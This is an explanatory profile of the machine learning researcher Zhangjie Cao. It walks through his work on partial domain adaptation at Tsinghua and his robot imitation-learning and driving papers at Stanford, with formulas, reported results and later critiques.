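# Zhangjie Cao: from domain adaptation research to robot learning at Stanford

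## Career and background

Zhangjie Cao is a machine learning researcher who started in transfer learning, the study of how to reuse what a model has learned in one setting in another. He earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a PhD in robot learning at Stanford University, then joined a quantitative hedge fund in China. Much of his work deals with problems where plenty of data exist but come from a different setting than the one the model must work in. For example, the labelled photographs may show another country's roads, or the recorded movements may come from a robot with a different number of joints.

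### Tsinghua and a lab in the US

Cao began doing research in 2015 as an undergraduate at Tsinghua, working with Mingsheng Long, who had finished his own doctorate there the year before. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022), he credits Long with bringing him into AI research and writes that he could apply for a PhD only because of the work he completed under Long's supervision. He received a B.E. in computer software in 2018, according to the author biography in *From Big to Small* (Cao, You and colleagues, 2022). Neither that biography nor his home page gives the year he enrolled.

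Cao had a second undergraduate advisor, Qixing Huang, and worked for a time in Huang's lab in the US. Cao writes that this helped him get used to research and life there before his PhD, but he doesn't name the university or give dates. The lab was probably at the University of Texas at Austin, which is Huang's affiliation on the paper they wrote with Karthik Ramani of Purdue University. Cao's affiliation on that paper is still Tsinghua.

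In *3D Object Classification via Spherical Projections* (2017), Cao, Huang and Ramani developed a way for a neural network to recognise 3D models of objects such as aeroplanes. Some existing methods divided the object into a grid of small cubes, usually no more than 40 to a side, which lost fine detail. Others used flat pictures of the object and had no good way to relate its front to its back. The three researchers instead placed the object inside an imaginary sphere. In one version, they shot a ray from each point on the sphere towards the centre and recorded how far it travelled before hitting the object. In the other, they rendered the object from 36 viewpoints around the sphere and arranged the pictures in a grid that kept their spatial order.

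Both versions produce images similar enough to ordinary ones that researchers can start with a network already trained on photographs. This mattered because labelled 3D models were scarce. ModelNet40, one of the two collections used for testing, has only 12,311 shapes in 40 categories. The paper reports results better than or competitive with the leading methods of the time. To use the method, one must know which way up the object goes, but not which side is the front.

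### Stanford

Cao started at Stanford in autumn 2018 and joined ILIAD, the lab of Dorsa Sadigh, who works on algorithms for autonomous systems that interact with people and other agents. The lab's *People* page lists him as a computer science PhD student from 2018 to 2022. By his own account, he had no experience in robotics when he arrived.

Cao continued to work on domain adaptation during his PhD. In the *About me* section of his home page, written during that period, he calls knowledge transfer an "interesting and charming topic" and describes trying to build domain adaptation into human-robot interaction so that a robot could cope with new environments. He also kept collaborating with Long. They submitted *From Big to Small*, the long journal version of their Tsinghua work, in March 2020 and revised it in July 2021, by which time Cao was well into his robotics research.

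He also interned at Waymo, the self-driving car company, with Yin Zhou and Drago Anguelov. According to the acknowledgements, he worked on 3D point cloud perception, which means working out what surrounds a car from the scattered points in space that its sensors measure. The acknowledgements don't give dates for the internship.

Cao's dissertation, *Learning from imperfect demonstrations*, is dated December 2022. Stanford's library record lists Sadigh as supervisor and Chelsea Finn and Guy Rosman as committee members. The dissertation argues that a robot can learn good behaviour from flawed recordings if the algorithm first identifies which parts are reliable.

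Cao thanks many collaborators. Yanan Sui advised him on research and finding a job, and Erdem Bıyık, a PhD student in the same lab, was a role model for hard work and time management. Cao also thanks other senior collaborators, including Stefano Ermon, Leonidas Guibas and Juan Carlos Niebles, and, from industry, Adrien Gaidon and Allan Raventos. Among his student co-authors, he singles out Zihan Wang, with whom he wrote several papers.

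### After the PhD

The lab page lists Cao's next position as quantitative research at JQ Investments in China. Of the thirteen former PhD students and postdocs on the page, only Cao and Mengxi Li, one of his co-authors, went next to a finance firm. The others went to universities or technology companies, several of them in robotics.

Preqin's *JQ Investments* profile describes the firm as a quantitative hedge fund manager based in Shanghai, founded in November 2014, with a Hong Kong office since 2020. JQ Investments' *2021 Spring Campus Recruiting* (2021), a notice on Tsinghua's careers site, claims an annual turnover above 2 trillion renminbi and more than eight years of "outstanding returns". The firm was less than seven years old at the time by Preqin's founding date, so either the record of returns began before the firm was founded or one of the two figures is wrong.

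According to the same notice, quantitative researchers look for statistical relationships in the firm's data and turn them into trading strategies, which requires Python and knowledge of machine learning. The firm advertised separately for deep learning researchers, ideally with a PhD and first-author publications. Cao's training fits the deep learning role at least as well, but the lab page lists only "Quant Research".

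It is unclear whether he is still there. The lab lists only each graduate's first job, even though it has added alumni as recent as 2026, and Cao is still described as a PhD student on his home page. Searches for his name found nothing newer.

The searches also found no public statement by him on AI safety, AI risk or AI policy. None of them targeted these topics, so this is fairly weak evidence, and they could easily have missed a remark in a talk or an interview. His home page lists his interests as robotics, human-robot interaction, machine learning and computer vision, and doesn't mention safety. Sadigh's lab describes her work as helping autonomous systems to interact "safely and reliably" with others, but it would be a stretch to infer Cao's views from that.

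### Domain adaptation

Readers of his papers need to know two sets of techniques, the earlier of which is domain adaptation. *From Big to Small* uses traffic signs as an example. Suppose a self-driving company has photographed signs in many countries and paid people to label each picture. It now wants to operate in a new country, where it can collect as many photographs as it likes but would rather not pay for labels again. The labelled photographs are the source domain, and those from the new country are the target domain.

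A network trained on the first collection will often do badly on the second because the lettering differs, and perhaps the colours or the light do too. Standard statistical learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is not true here. Domain adaptation uses the labelled pictures from the first collection (the source) and the unlabelled pictures from the second (the target) to train a network that makes few mistakes on the target.

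The network can be split into two parts. The feature extractor turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier turns those features into a label such as "stop" or "no entry". If a stop sign produces the same features whichever country the picture is from, a classifier trained on the source will also work on the target. The task is then to find features that capture the sign's meaning but not the look of the country.

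One way to do this is to measure how far apart the two sets of features lie, with some statistical distance, and train the network to shrink it. Long's deep adaptation network, which he published with colleagues in 2015, the year Cao began working with him, does that. Adversarial alignment replaces the fixed distance with a second network, the discriminator. It sees only the features and has to guess which domain each picture came from. Training then pulls in several directions at once:

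- The feature extractor and the classifier learn to label the source pictures correctly.
- The discriminator learns to tell source features from target features.
- The feature extractor also learns to make the discriminator fail.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. When training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance, and the features contain little information about where a picture was taken.

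This does not guarantee success, because the discriminator compares the two sets of features as wholes, and nothing in the procedure so far checks that the new country's stop signs are matched with the old stop signs rather than with "no entry". The method also assumes that both domains contain the same classes, which nobody can verify when the target has no labels. The assumption fails if the new country uses only some of the signs in the collection. Cao, Long and colleagues (2018) set out to handle this case, called partial domain adaptation, in *Partial Transfer Learning with Selective Adversarial Networks*.

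### Imitation learning

At Stanford, Cao moved from training models to predict labels to training them to choose actions. Imitation learning trains a robot or a simulated agent from recordings of someone doing the task. In parking a car, for example, the state at each moment is the car's position, angle and distance to the kerb, and the action is what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. A recording of someone's states and actions while parking is called a demonstration. The rule the learner acquires for choosing an action in any given state is called its policy.

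To score a policy, researchers usually define a reward for each step: something positive for ending up in the space, say, and a small penalty for every second spent getting there. Cao writes the expected return of a policy π as

η(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at time t. The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average over many attempts, since neither the starting position nor the outcome of an action need be the same every time. An optimal policy is one that makes this number as large as possible. In the basic form of imitation learning the learner never sees the rewards and has only the recordings to go on.

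Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It treats the neighbour's action in each recorded state as the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the average of ‖π(s) − a‖, the gap between the action the policy picks in a recorded state and the action the neighbour took there. If the neighbour turned the wheel by 30 degrees and the policy picks 20, the gap is 10 degrees.

An advantage is that the learner does not need to touch a car during any of this. But afterwards, a slight steering error puts the car at an angle that the neighbour never got into. The recordings don't show what to do next, so the following error is likely to be larger.

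Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, brings back the discriminator. The learner parks the car again and again, and the discriminator D looks at single moments, each a state paired with an action, and judges whether they come from the learner or from the neighbour. In Cao's notation D(s, a) runs from 0 to 1, and the discriminator trains to reduce

E over the learner's driving [ −log D(s, a) ] + E over the demonstrations [ −log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

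This pushes D towards 1 on the learner's moments and towards 0 on the neighbour's. The learner then treats −log D(s, a) as its reward and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. A moment with a D of 0.9, an obvious learner's move, earns about 0.1. One with a D of 0.1 could pass for the neighbour's and earns about 2.3. A further term pays the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. (The dissertation prints the learner's loss as an average over the demonstrations. That looks like a slip, since the learner's choices could not change such an average; it should run over the learner's own driving.)

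GAIL therefore matches how often each combination of state and action occurs over whole attempts, whereas behaviour cloning matches one action at a time. A learner that drifts into odd angles gets low rewards there, which encourages it to steer back. GAIL needs a great deal of practice, which is easier to provide in a simulator than with a real car. Cao also uses a closely related method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It trains its discriminator in a similar way but recovers from it an explicit reward function, intended to remain valid if the physics of the task changes.

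In their standard form, all of these methods assume that the neighbour parks well. If the neighbour clips the kerb one time in three, a perfect imitator will clip it just as often. The neighbour's car may also have a tighter turning circle than the learner's, which would make some of the recorded manoeuvres impossible to copy, even good ones.

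## Tsinghua: adapting when the target has fewer classes

Cao was first author of three conference papers on partial domain adaptation, where the target contains only some of the source's classes. This is common because people who need labelled pictures tend to use a large general collection such as ImageNet, one version of which covers a thousand kinds of object. Someone with unlabelled photographs of a few dozen kinds can reasonably hope that ImageNet includes them all, but won't know which of the thousand they are. Cao's three methods all estimate which source classes the target contains and give the others less weight.

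### Why the extra classes do harm

Office-31, a standard test collection, has 4,652 pictures in 31 classes from three places: Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Suppose the source has all 31 classes and the target has only ten. The 21 source classes that the target lacks are called outlier classes. Adversarial alignment pushes the source and target features toward the same overall distribution. If the classes are equally large, about 68% of the source features belong to outlier classes, and the target features can match the source exactly only if 68% of them fall in the same region as those outlier features. The classifier has learned to give outlier labels to everything in that region, so it would get at most 32% of the target pictures right. Training rarely produces an exact match, but it moves the features toward one.

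This is called negative transfer, which means that source data make performance on the target worse than it would be without them. But the target has no labels, so a classifier can't be trained without the source data. Cao's papers therefore compare each method with a network trained on the labelled source pictures without alignment. Strictly speaking, this comparison measures the harm from alignment rather than from the source data themselves.

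### One discriminator per class

In the first of the three papers, Cao and colleagues replaced the single discriminator with one for each source class and called the result a selective adversarial network, or SAN. Cao's co-authors were Long, Jianmin Wang and Michael I. Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley. The paper appeared online in July 2017 and at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in June 2018.

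Each discriminator should compare source and target pictures of one class, but the target pictures are unlabelled. SAN therefore uses the classifier's guesses, weighting picture x in the discriminator for class k by pₖ(x), the probability that the classifier gives to that class. If the classifier rates a photograph from the new country as 70% stop sign, 20% no entry and 10% give way, the photograph has a weight of 0.7 in the stop-sign discriminator, 0.2 in the no-entry discriminator and 0.1 in the give-way discriminator.

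A further weight, γₖ, applies to each discriminator as a whole. It is the average of pₖ(x) over all the target pictures, and it should be small for outlier classes because few target pictures look like them. The total loss of the discriminators is

Σₖ γₖ · (average over all pictures x of pₖ(x) · Lₖ(x)),

where Lₖ(x) is the loss of discriminator k on picture x.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method now depends heavily on the classifier's predictions. They added a term that penalises the entropy of those predictions on the target, −Σₖ pₖ(x) log pₖ(x). Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability and zero when it gives one class all of the probability, so the term pushes the classifier towards confident predictions.

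They started from AlexNet, an image network already trained on ImageNet. Averaged over six pairings of source and target in Office-31, AlexNet without alignment got 76.9% of the target pictures right. Ordinary adversarial alignment lowered this to 63.1%, while SAN raised it to 87.3%. In a larger test, the source was ImageNet with 1,000 classes and the target was 84 classes from Caltech-256, another photograph collection. AlexNet without alignment got 52.4%, ordinary adversarial alignment 51.3% and SAN 68.5%.

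It is less clear how much of this comes from the selection. On the ImageNet task, SAN reached 66.8% without its selective weighting but only 55.3% without the entropy term. The entropy term isn't specific to partial domain adaptation, and an earlier method of Long's used one. Cao and colleagues argue that it lowers the probability of irrelevant classes, which improves the selection, but this can't explain most of the gain, since the variant without selection had no selection weights to improve. The two parts contributed more equally with Caltech-256 as the source and Office-31 as the target, where removing either one lowered accuracy by between 6 and 10 points.

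### Weighting whole classes

SAN needs a thousand discriminators for ImageNet. Its classifier also trains on every source class at full weight, so it learns to tell apart signs that the new country doesn't have. In *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2018), Cao, Lijia Ma, Long and Wang went back to a single discriminator and put weights on the source classes themselves. They presented the method, known as PADA, at ECCV, another major vision conference, with Cao again as first author.

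The weights start from the same average as in SAN. For nₜ target pictures,

γₖ = (1/nₜ) Σᵢ pₖ(xᵢ),

and PADA then divides every γₖ by the largest of them. Suppose the collection contains only stop signs, no-entry signs and kangaroo warnings, and the classifier's mean predictions on the target are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. Dividing by 0.55 gives weights of 1, 0.73 and 0.09. Without this step the weights would add up to 1, and with a thousand classes most of them would be tiny.

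The weights scale both losses on the source pictures. A kangaroo warning counts only 0.09 times as much as a stop sign when the classifier learns the labels, and again when the discriminator learns to tell the domains apart. Target pictures always count in full. The feature extractor and the classifier together minimise

source average of [ γ_y · L_class ] − λ · source average of [ γ_y · L_domain ] − λ · target average of [ L_domain ],

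where y is the true label of a source picture and λ sets the strength of the alignment. The minus signs are there because the feature extractor learns to make the discriminator fail.

Averaging predictions over the whole target limits the effect of scattered mistakes. If the classifier mistakes one stop sign in fifty for a kangaroo warning, the kangaroo weight barely changes. But when the mean prediction for a sign is 0.05, the country may not use that sign, or the sign may appear in 5% of the pictures. PADA gives the sign a low weight either way. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2025) notes that class weights can hurt accuracy on the rarer target classes for this reason.

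The team used ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, for these experiments. On Office-31, PADA reached 92.7%, compared with 75.6% without alignment and 42.4% with ordinary alignment. They also tested on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four styles, from clip art to photographs, and kept 25 classes in the target. PADA reached 62.1%, compared with 53.7% without alignment and 47.4% with ordinary alignment.

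Both uses of the weights mattered. On Office-Home, accuracy fell to 55.6% when the team removed the weights from the classifier, and to 52.1%, worse than with no alignment at all, when they removed them from the discriminator. The weights also looked sensible, since with ImageNet as the source, the 84 shared classes had more total weight than the 916 outlier classes. However, accuracy on that task rose by only 3.4 points.

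### Weighting single pictures

PADA gives every picture in a class the same weight, but some pictures of a shared class may be of little use for the target. In *Learning to Transfer Examples for Partial Domain Adaptation*, Cao, You and colleagues (2019) weighted each source picture separately, using a method they called the example transfer network (ETN). Cao and Kaichao You contributed equally and are listed first, in alphabetical order, followed by Long, Wang and Qiang Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Cao was at Stanford by the time the paper appeared at CVPR 2019, though it lists him at Tsinghua.

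ETN uses a second discriminator only to set the weights, and the feature extractor isn't trained to fool it. This discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the source. A source picture's weight is one minus that probability, so source pictures that look more like target pictures get more weight.

A discriminator like this could go by lighting or background and ignore what the picture shows. To prevent that, Cao and colleagues tied it to the labels. An extra classifier gives each picture a score z for every source class, and ETN turns the score for class c into

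exp(z_c) / (K + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)),

where K is the number of source classes. Without the K in the denominator, these outputs would always add up to 1. With it, they add up to less, and the sum comes close to 1 only if the picture strongly resembles some source class. ETN takes this sum as the probability that the picture came from the source.

With three classes, for example, a picture with scores of 4, 0 and 0 gets a sum of 0.95 and a weight of 0.05. A less typical one with scores of 1, 0 and 0 gets a sum of 0.61 and a weight of 0.39. ETN then divides the weights by their average in the batch, so in a batch of just these two pictures, they would become 0.23 and 1.77. The weights scale the losses of both the classifier and the main discriminator, as in PADA, and ETN also has an entropy term, as SAN does. Cao later used a similar idea to weight robot demonstrations.

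ETN reached 96.7% accuracy on Office-31 and 70.5% on Office-Home, compared with 95.0% and 65.3% for SAN using the same network. Without the extra classifier, which ties the weights to the labels, ETN's accuracy on Office-Home dropped to 61.8%, about the same as with no adaptation. On the larger collections, ETN beat SAN by 5.5 points when adapting from ImageNet to Caltech-256 but lost narrowly in the other direction.

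### How large the gains were

These results date from 2017 to 2019 and come from networks that are small by today's standards. They are hard to compare even with each other. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on Office-31 in each of the three papers.

| Method | SAN paper (AlexNet) | PADA paper (ResNet-50) | ETN paper (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 76.9 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
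| Ordinary adversarial alignment | 63.1 | 42.4 | 86.5 |
| SAN | 87.3 | – | 95.0 |
| PADA | – | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| ETN | – | – | 96.7 |

Between the PADA and ETN papers, the score of ordinary alignment more than doubled on the same pictures with the same kind of network. Negative transfer shrank from 33 points to about half a point. PADA's score stayed the same to the last decimal, so the team apparently copied it and reran only the baselines. They don't explain the change, but the earlier baselines were probably poorly tuned. The same thing happened on Office-Home, where PADA's lead over no alignment fell from 8.4 points to 0.7. ETN's 9-point lead there is more convincing because it is measured against the stronger baseline.

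(The ETN paper also has a slip in its results for VGG, an older network. It prints an average of 96.74% for ETN on Office-31, but the six accuracies in that row average 93.88%, which is much closer to PADA's 92.54%.)

An outside team later found a similarly small advantage for PADA. Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022), in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, rebuilt PADA and five later methods with the same network and ran each three times. On Office-Home, PADA got 63.7%, against 61.9% for training on the source alone. On VisDA, which pairs computer renderings with real photographs, PADA did worse than no adaptation, with 54.6% against 59.5%. The PADA paper had reported a 10-point gain there. The team didn't test SAN or ETN.

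Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because Salvador and colleagues used the target's labels to choose the settings. Without those labels, researchers have no direct way to check how strong to make the alignment or when to stop training. According to their survey, the PADA team and most of its successors picked the best point in training by looking at accuracy on the target, even though the problem assumes that target labels are unavailable.

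Salvador and colleagues tried four selection rules that use no target labels. With these rules, PADA's accuracy on VisDA ranged from 32% to 57%, and one newer method lost 30 points on Office-Home. Only one combination of method and selection rule did reasonably well on both datasets. A hundred labelled target pictures were enough to get within about a point of the best result in almost all cases, so it is probably worth labelling that many when possible.

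### When the predictions are wrong

The main objection to SAN and PADA is that they weight classes using the classifier's predictions on the target, which can be badly wrong early in training. Suppose the new country's give-way signs resemble kangaroo warnings. The classifier puts many of them in the kangaroo class, and averaging the predictions doesn't help because the mistakes all go the same way. The kangaroo weight rises, kangaroo warnings count for more in training, and the alignment pulls the give-way signs further towards them. This becomes more likely as the gap between the domains grows, which is also when domain adaptation is most needed.

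ETN is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't average the main classifier's predictions on the target. But it depends on source pictures from shared classes looking more like the target than pictures from outlier classes do.

Cao himself replied in *From Big to Small*, the journal paper that he and You wrote as equal contributors, with Ziyang Zhang of Huawei, Wang and Long. They prove a bound on the error in the estimated class probabilities and extend SAN to SAN++. The new version applies class weights to the classifier as well, and keeps updating them during training. It also trains on the target pictures, using the network's own predictions as labels. This still relies on the predictions, in the hope that better training will correct them.

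In the journal paper, Cao and colleagues also argue for weighting over a rival approach that discards suspected outliers, because that approach can't recover a useful picture it discards by mistake. They report that SAN++ still performed decently when the target classes were subclasses of the source classes, a harder test on which many other methods failed.

Other researchers tried to depend less on the weights. In *A Balanced and Uncertainty-aware Approach for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2020), Liang and colleagues add some source pictures to the target during alignment so that both sides contain the same classes. This method did much better than PADA in the 2022 comparison and scored 76.0% on Office-Home. In *Selective Partial Domain Adaptation* (2022), Guo, Zhu and Zhang instead align each target picture with the most similar source picture. Source pictures that resemble nothing in the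 target play no part in this alignment, but the classifier still trains on them. The team also adds target pictures with confident predicted labels to the training data, though some of those labels may be wrong.

Much of the recent work uses optimal transport, which looks for the way to move one set of features onto the other with the least total movement. The unbalanced version can leave some features where they are, which suits a source with outlier classes. Chen and colleagues compute one such plan for single pictures and another for whole classes, and use each to correct the other, so that a few wrong predictions have less influence on the weights. *Soft-Masked Semi-Dual Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) also uses optimal transport.

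Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction*, argue that even small weights on outlier classes do harm. In the ImageNet task, 916 outlier classes with a weight of 0.09 each would together count for about as much as 84 shared classes with a weight of 1. The researchers instead build a new training set by blending pairs of source pictures from the same class, and draw the classes in the proportions they expect in the target. Those proportions are unknown, so the method still needs a good estimate of them.

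Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) go further in the most recent criticism, *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*. They argue that good weights generally require a negligible gap between the domains. They also doubt that outlier classes always lie further from the target than shared ones, because a single shared class can vary more between domains than two different classes differ from each other. They think this assumption holds only among close neighbours in the feature space, so their method compares pictures locally. They report that it generally beats earlier methods.

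So researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, though perhaps not very many, since Chuan-Xian Ren and Hong Yan co-wrote three of the papers from 2025 and 2026. Others have changed the set-up. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) describes a method that adapts a network without access to the source pictures, with help from a model trained on images and text. It includes a test on Office-Home with fewer classes in the target. The added model provides a second source of information about what the target pictures show, which SAN and PADA lacked.

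### Other papers with Long

Cao also worked with Long on image retrieval. In *HashNet* (2017), Cao, Long, Wang and Philip S. Yu trained a network to turn each picture into a short string of bits, with similar strings for similar pictures, so that a computer can search a large collection quickly. It is hard to train a network to output bits because the jump from 0 to 1 has no slope that training can use, so HashNet starts with a smooth curve and gradually sharpens it into a step.

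He was second author, after Long, of *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2018), with Wang and Jordan. The discriminator receives the classifier's predictions along with the features, which encourages it to compare examples of the same class, so that alignment doesn't match stop signs with no-entry signs. *Universal Domain Adaptation* (2019), on which Cao was third author, after You and Long and before Wang and Jordan, drops the assumption that the source includes every target class. Either domain may have classes of its own, and the model should mark target pictures from unfamiliar classes as unknown.

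During his PhD, Cao wrote several more transfer learning papers with Long's group, with Yang Shu as first author. Cao was second author of *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (2021), on learning from several sources with different classes when the target isn't available during training. He was third author of *Zoo-Tuning* (2021), which combines the parameters of several pretrained models for a new task, and second author of *Hub-Pathway* (2022), which sends each input to the pretrained models most likely to help.

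## First robotics work at Stanford: driving and learning from different bodies

Three of Cao's five early robotics papers at Stanford deal with driving or movement around obstacles. The other two return to a problem he studied at Tsinghua, source data that do more harm than good, but the data now come from robots with different bodies.

### Near-accident driving

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left and a truck hides an oncoming car. The first car can go if the oncoming car is slowing down, but has to wait if it is travelling slightly faster. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, call such a sudden change in the right action a phase transition. Neural networks tend to choose similar actions in similar states, so near a phase transition they tend to choose something in between, and pulling halfway out may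 be worse than either going or waiting.

Cao and Erdem Bıyık contributed equally to the paper, which they presented at the robotics conference RSS with co-authors from Stanford and Toyota Research Institute. Their method, H-REIL, first uses imitation learning to train two policies, one on recordings of aggressive driving and one on recordings of timid driving. Each style is fairly consistent, so a small number of recordings can be enough. Reinforcement learning then trains a third policy to choose, at regular intervals, which of the two should drive. The third policy receives a small penalty for every step and a very large one for a collision.

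The team divided the work this way because it is hard to write a reward for driving like an impatient person, but easy to record someone driving that way. People can't easily demonstrate when to switch styles, so the third policy learns this from a simple reward for arriving quickly without crashing. It also has only two options to explore, far fewer than all the combinations of steering and throttle.

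Cao and colleagues prove that the best possible switching rule does at least as well as either style alone. This is true almost by definition, since the rule can use the same style every time, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best rule. They also give a small example in which switching at random does worse than sticking with either style, so the timing of the switches matters.

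They tested H-REIL in five scenarios:

- crossing an intersection where a building hides the other car
- following a car that sometimes stops abruptly
- meeting an oncoming car that cuts into the lane
- turning left while a truck hides the oncoming car
- merging in front of a car that may speed up to prevent it

On average, the other car was absent or harmless half the time, which penalised a policy that always braked. The team used CARLO, a simple two-dimensional simulator built in the lab, and CARLA, a more realistic one that provides camera images. For each style, they recorded 80,000 drives in CARLO and 100 in CARLA. Hand-written rules controlled the car in the first four scenarios, and a person drove in the merging scenario.

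The team compared H-REIL with the aggressive policy, the timid policy, random switching between them, and a single policy that imitated all the recordings. In 100 test runs per scenario in CARLA, H-REIL's average reward was at least as high as that of each alternative. It generally collided about as often as the timid policy and less often than the others, and it finished sooner than the timid policy. The single policy had apparently copied both driving styles without learning when to use each. In 500 runs of the intersection scenario, its drives split into a group that took 20 to 22 seconds and a safer group that took 25 to 28.

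The team also asked 49 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate merging manoeuvres from 1 to 7. The raters preferred H-REIL to the aggressive policy, the timid policy and the single imitator (p < 0.005).

The reward comparison somewhat favours H-REIL, because the team balanced the penalties for time and collisions so that neither style would win by itself. They also didn't compare H-REIL with a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone, although they argue that such a policy would explore too inefficiently. They acknowledge, among other limits, that they designed the scenarios by hand and tested only two styles.

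### Passing an obstacle on the other side

Gradual change causes a different problem when a robot has learned to pass an obstacle on the right and now has to pass it on the left. One approach is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the old policy on the new task. *Transfer Reinforcement Learning across Homotopy Classes* (Cao, Kwon and Sadigh, 2021) points out that small changes to a policy move its path a little at a time, so on the way from right to left, the path has to go through the obstacle. Collisions carry a heavy penalty, so training pushes the policy back to where it started.

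Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can be bent into the other without touching a barrier. Cao and colleagues extend the idea to non-physical barriers, such as angles at which a robot shouldn't hold a spoon. They prove that under certain continuity conditions, a continuous change in the policy produces a continuous change in the path. So if the training steps are small enough, fine-tuning a policy from one class to another has to move its path through the barrier.

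Their solution, Ease-In-Ease-Out, first removes the penalty for hitting the barrier and trains the policy on the new task. It then restores the penalty in stages, either by increasing it or by enlarging the region where it applies. They prove that, with a single barrier and small enough stages, enlarging the region can always reach the best policy, provided that reinforcement learning succeeds at each stage.

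In one simulated test, a robot arm had to reach for a table on the other side of a wall. Ease-In-Ease-Out needed about 309,000 training steps in one direction and 274,000 in the other. Ordinary fine-tuning, three more elaborate versions of it and training from scratch all failed to learn the task within 500,000 steps in most runs. The advantage was less clear on easier tasks. In a simple navigation test, training from scratch was faster than Ease-In-Ease-Out for three of the four obstacle sizes. Cao and colleagues include training from scratch only as a reference because it transfers nothing, but someone with an easy task would probably use it.

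The method also requires knowing where the barriers are and switching off their penalties, which usually means using a simulator. One test adapts a policy for feeding someone with an upright head to feeding a disabled person whose chin points upwards. The spoon has to tilt down instead of up, and at the angles in between, food may end up on the person's nose or chin. Ease-In-Ease-Out took 416,000 steps, compared with 494,000 from scratch. That is too much practice to do on a patient, especially with the penalty for bad angles removed.

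### Predicting other road users

Self-driving cars also have to predict where other road users will go. A network that predicts one driver's path can use attention, a set of weights that add up to 1 and represent how much each of the other road users matters to that driver. In *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) argue that these weights shouldn't change abruptly, because drivers shift their attention deliberately and fairly slowly. They presented the paper at ICRA, another robotics conference.

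They add a penalty on changes in attention to the training loss:

Σₜ Σᵢ √( Σⱼ (θᵢⱼ,ₜ − θᵢⱼ,ₜ₋₁)² ),

where θᵢⱼ,ₜ is the attention that driver i pays to road user j at time t. If a driver's weights on two cars go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is about 1.13. It comes to the same total if the change happens steadily over several steps. Switching back and forth costs another 1.13 each time, so the penalty mainly discourages flicker.

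The team tested this on two simulated scenarios and on INTERACTION, a dataset of real driving. In one simulation, two cars swap lanes while 20 irrelevant cars drive nearby. The team used 50 training examples with one of the two cars in front and fewer with the other in front, to see whether the penalty helped with rarer events. They report that their method had the lowest prediction errors throughout and needed less data.

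*Smooth-Trajectron++* (Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov, 2023), from Delft University of Technology, later added the penalty to an established prediction model, Trajectron++, with mixed results. On nuScenes, a set of city driving data, one of the better settings reduced the error in a vehicle's predicted position four seconds ahead from 3.87 to 3.50 metres. But the original Trajectron++ paper had reported 2.20 metres without the penalty, which Westerhout and colleagues could not reproduce. On highD, which contains mostly cars, they found no consistent benefit. These results don't quite test Cao's version, because Trajectron++ divides its attention between types of road user, such as cars and pedestrians, and not between individuals.

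### Demonstrations the learner can't follow

Cao's two papers on feasibility address a problem that arises when one robot learns from recordings of another with a different body. For example, a lab might record a robot arm with seven joints putting books on a shelf, then buy an arm with three joints. The old arm sometimes moved over the books already on the shelf and sometimes around them. The new arm can move only within one plane, so it can go over the books but not around them. If it imitates the recordings that go around, it may hit the books.

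Some earlier methods ignored the recorded actions, since those belong to another body, and had the learner follow the recorded states as closely as possible. That doesn't help if the learner can't reach those states. Cao instead gave each demonstration a feasibility weight from 0 to 1, much as his example transfer network had weighted individual pictures.

#### Replaying the demonstration

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) estimate feasibility by having the learner replay each demonstration in a simulator. They need an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two states and outputs the action most likely to lead from one to the other. The procedure has four steps:

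1. The learner moves at random, and the inverse dynamics model trains on the results.
2. The learner starts in the first state of the demonstration.
3. At each step, the model picks an action to get from the learner's current state to the next state in the demonstration, and the learner takes it.
4. The average distance between the learner's states and the recorded ones determines the feasibility.

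A demonstration gets a feasibility of 1 if this distance is below a lower threshold and 0 if it is above an upper one. Between the two, feasibility falls linearly, so with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, a distance of 0.2 gives a feasibility of 0.75. This keeps demonstrations that the learner can almost follow, which a yes-or-no test would discard. The lower threshold allows for errors in the model, since even a demonstration that the learner could follow perfectly won't replay perfectly.

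Cao and Sadigh also wanted to handle demonstrations that were simply bad, so they multiply feasibility by a second score for optimality. This score can't depend on the return alone. A car that starts next to its destination will collect a higher return than one that starts far away, even if both drive perfectly, and the learner needs examples of both. They therefore compare each demonstration's return η with the best return f among feasible demonstrations that start nearby:

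optimality = exp( −(η − f)² / 2σ² ).

The score is 1 for a demonstration that matches the best one and drops towards 0 as the gap grows, at a rate set by σ. A demonstration with a feasibility of 0.75 and an optimality of 0.4 has a weight of 0.3. The imitation algorithm then samples demonstrations in proportion to their weights.

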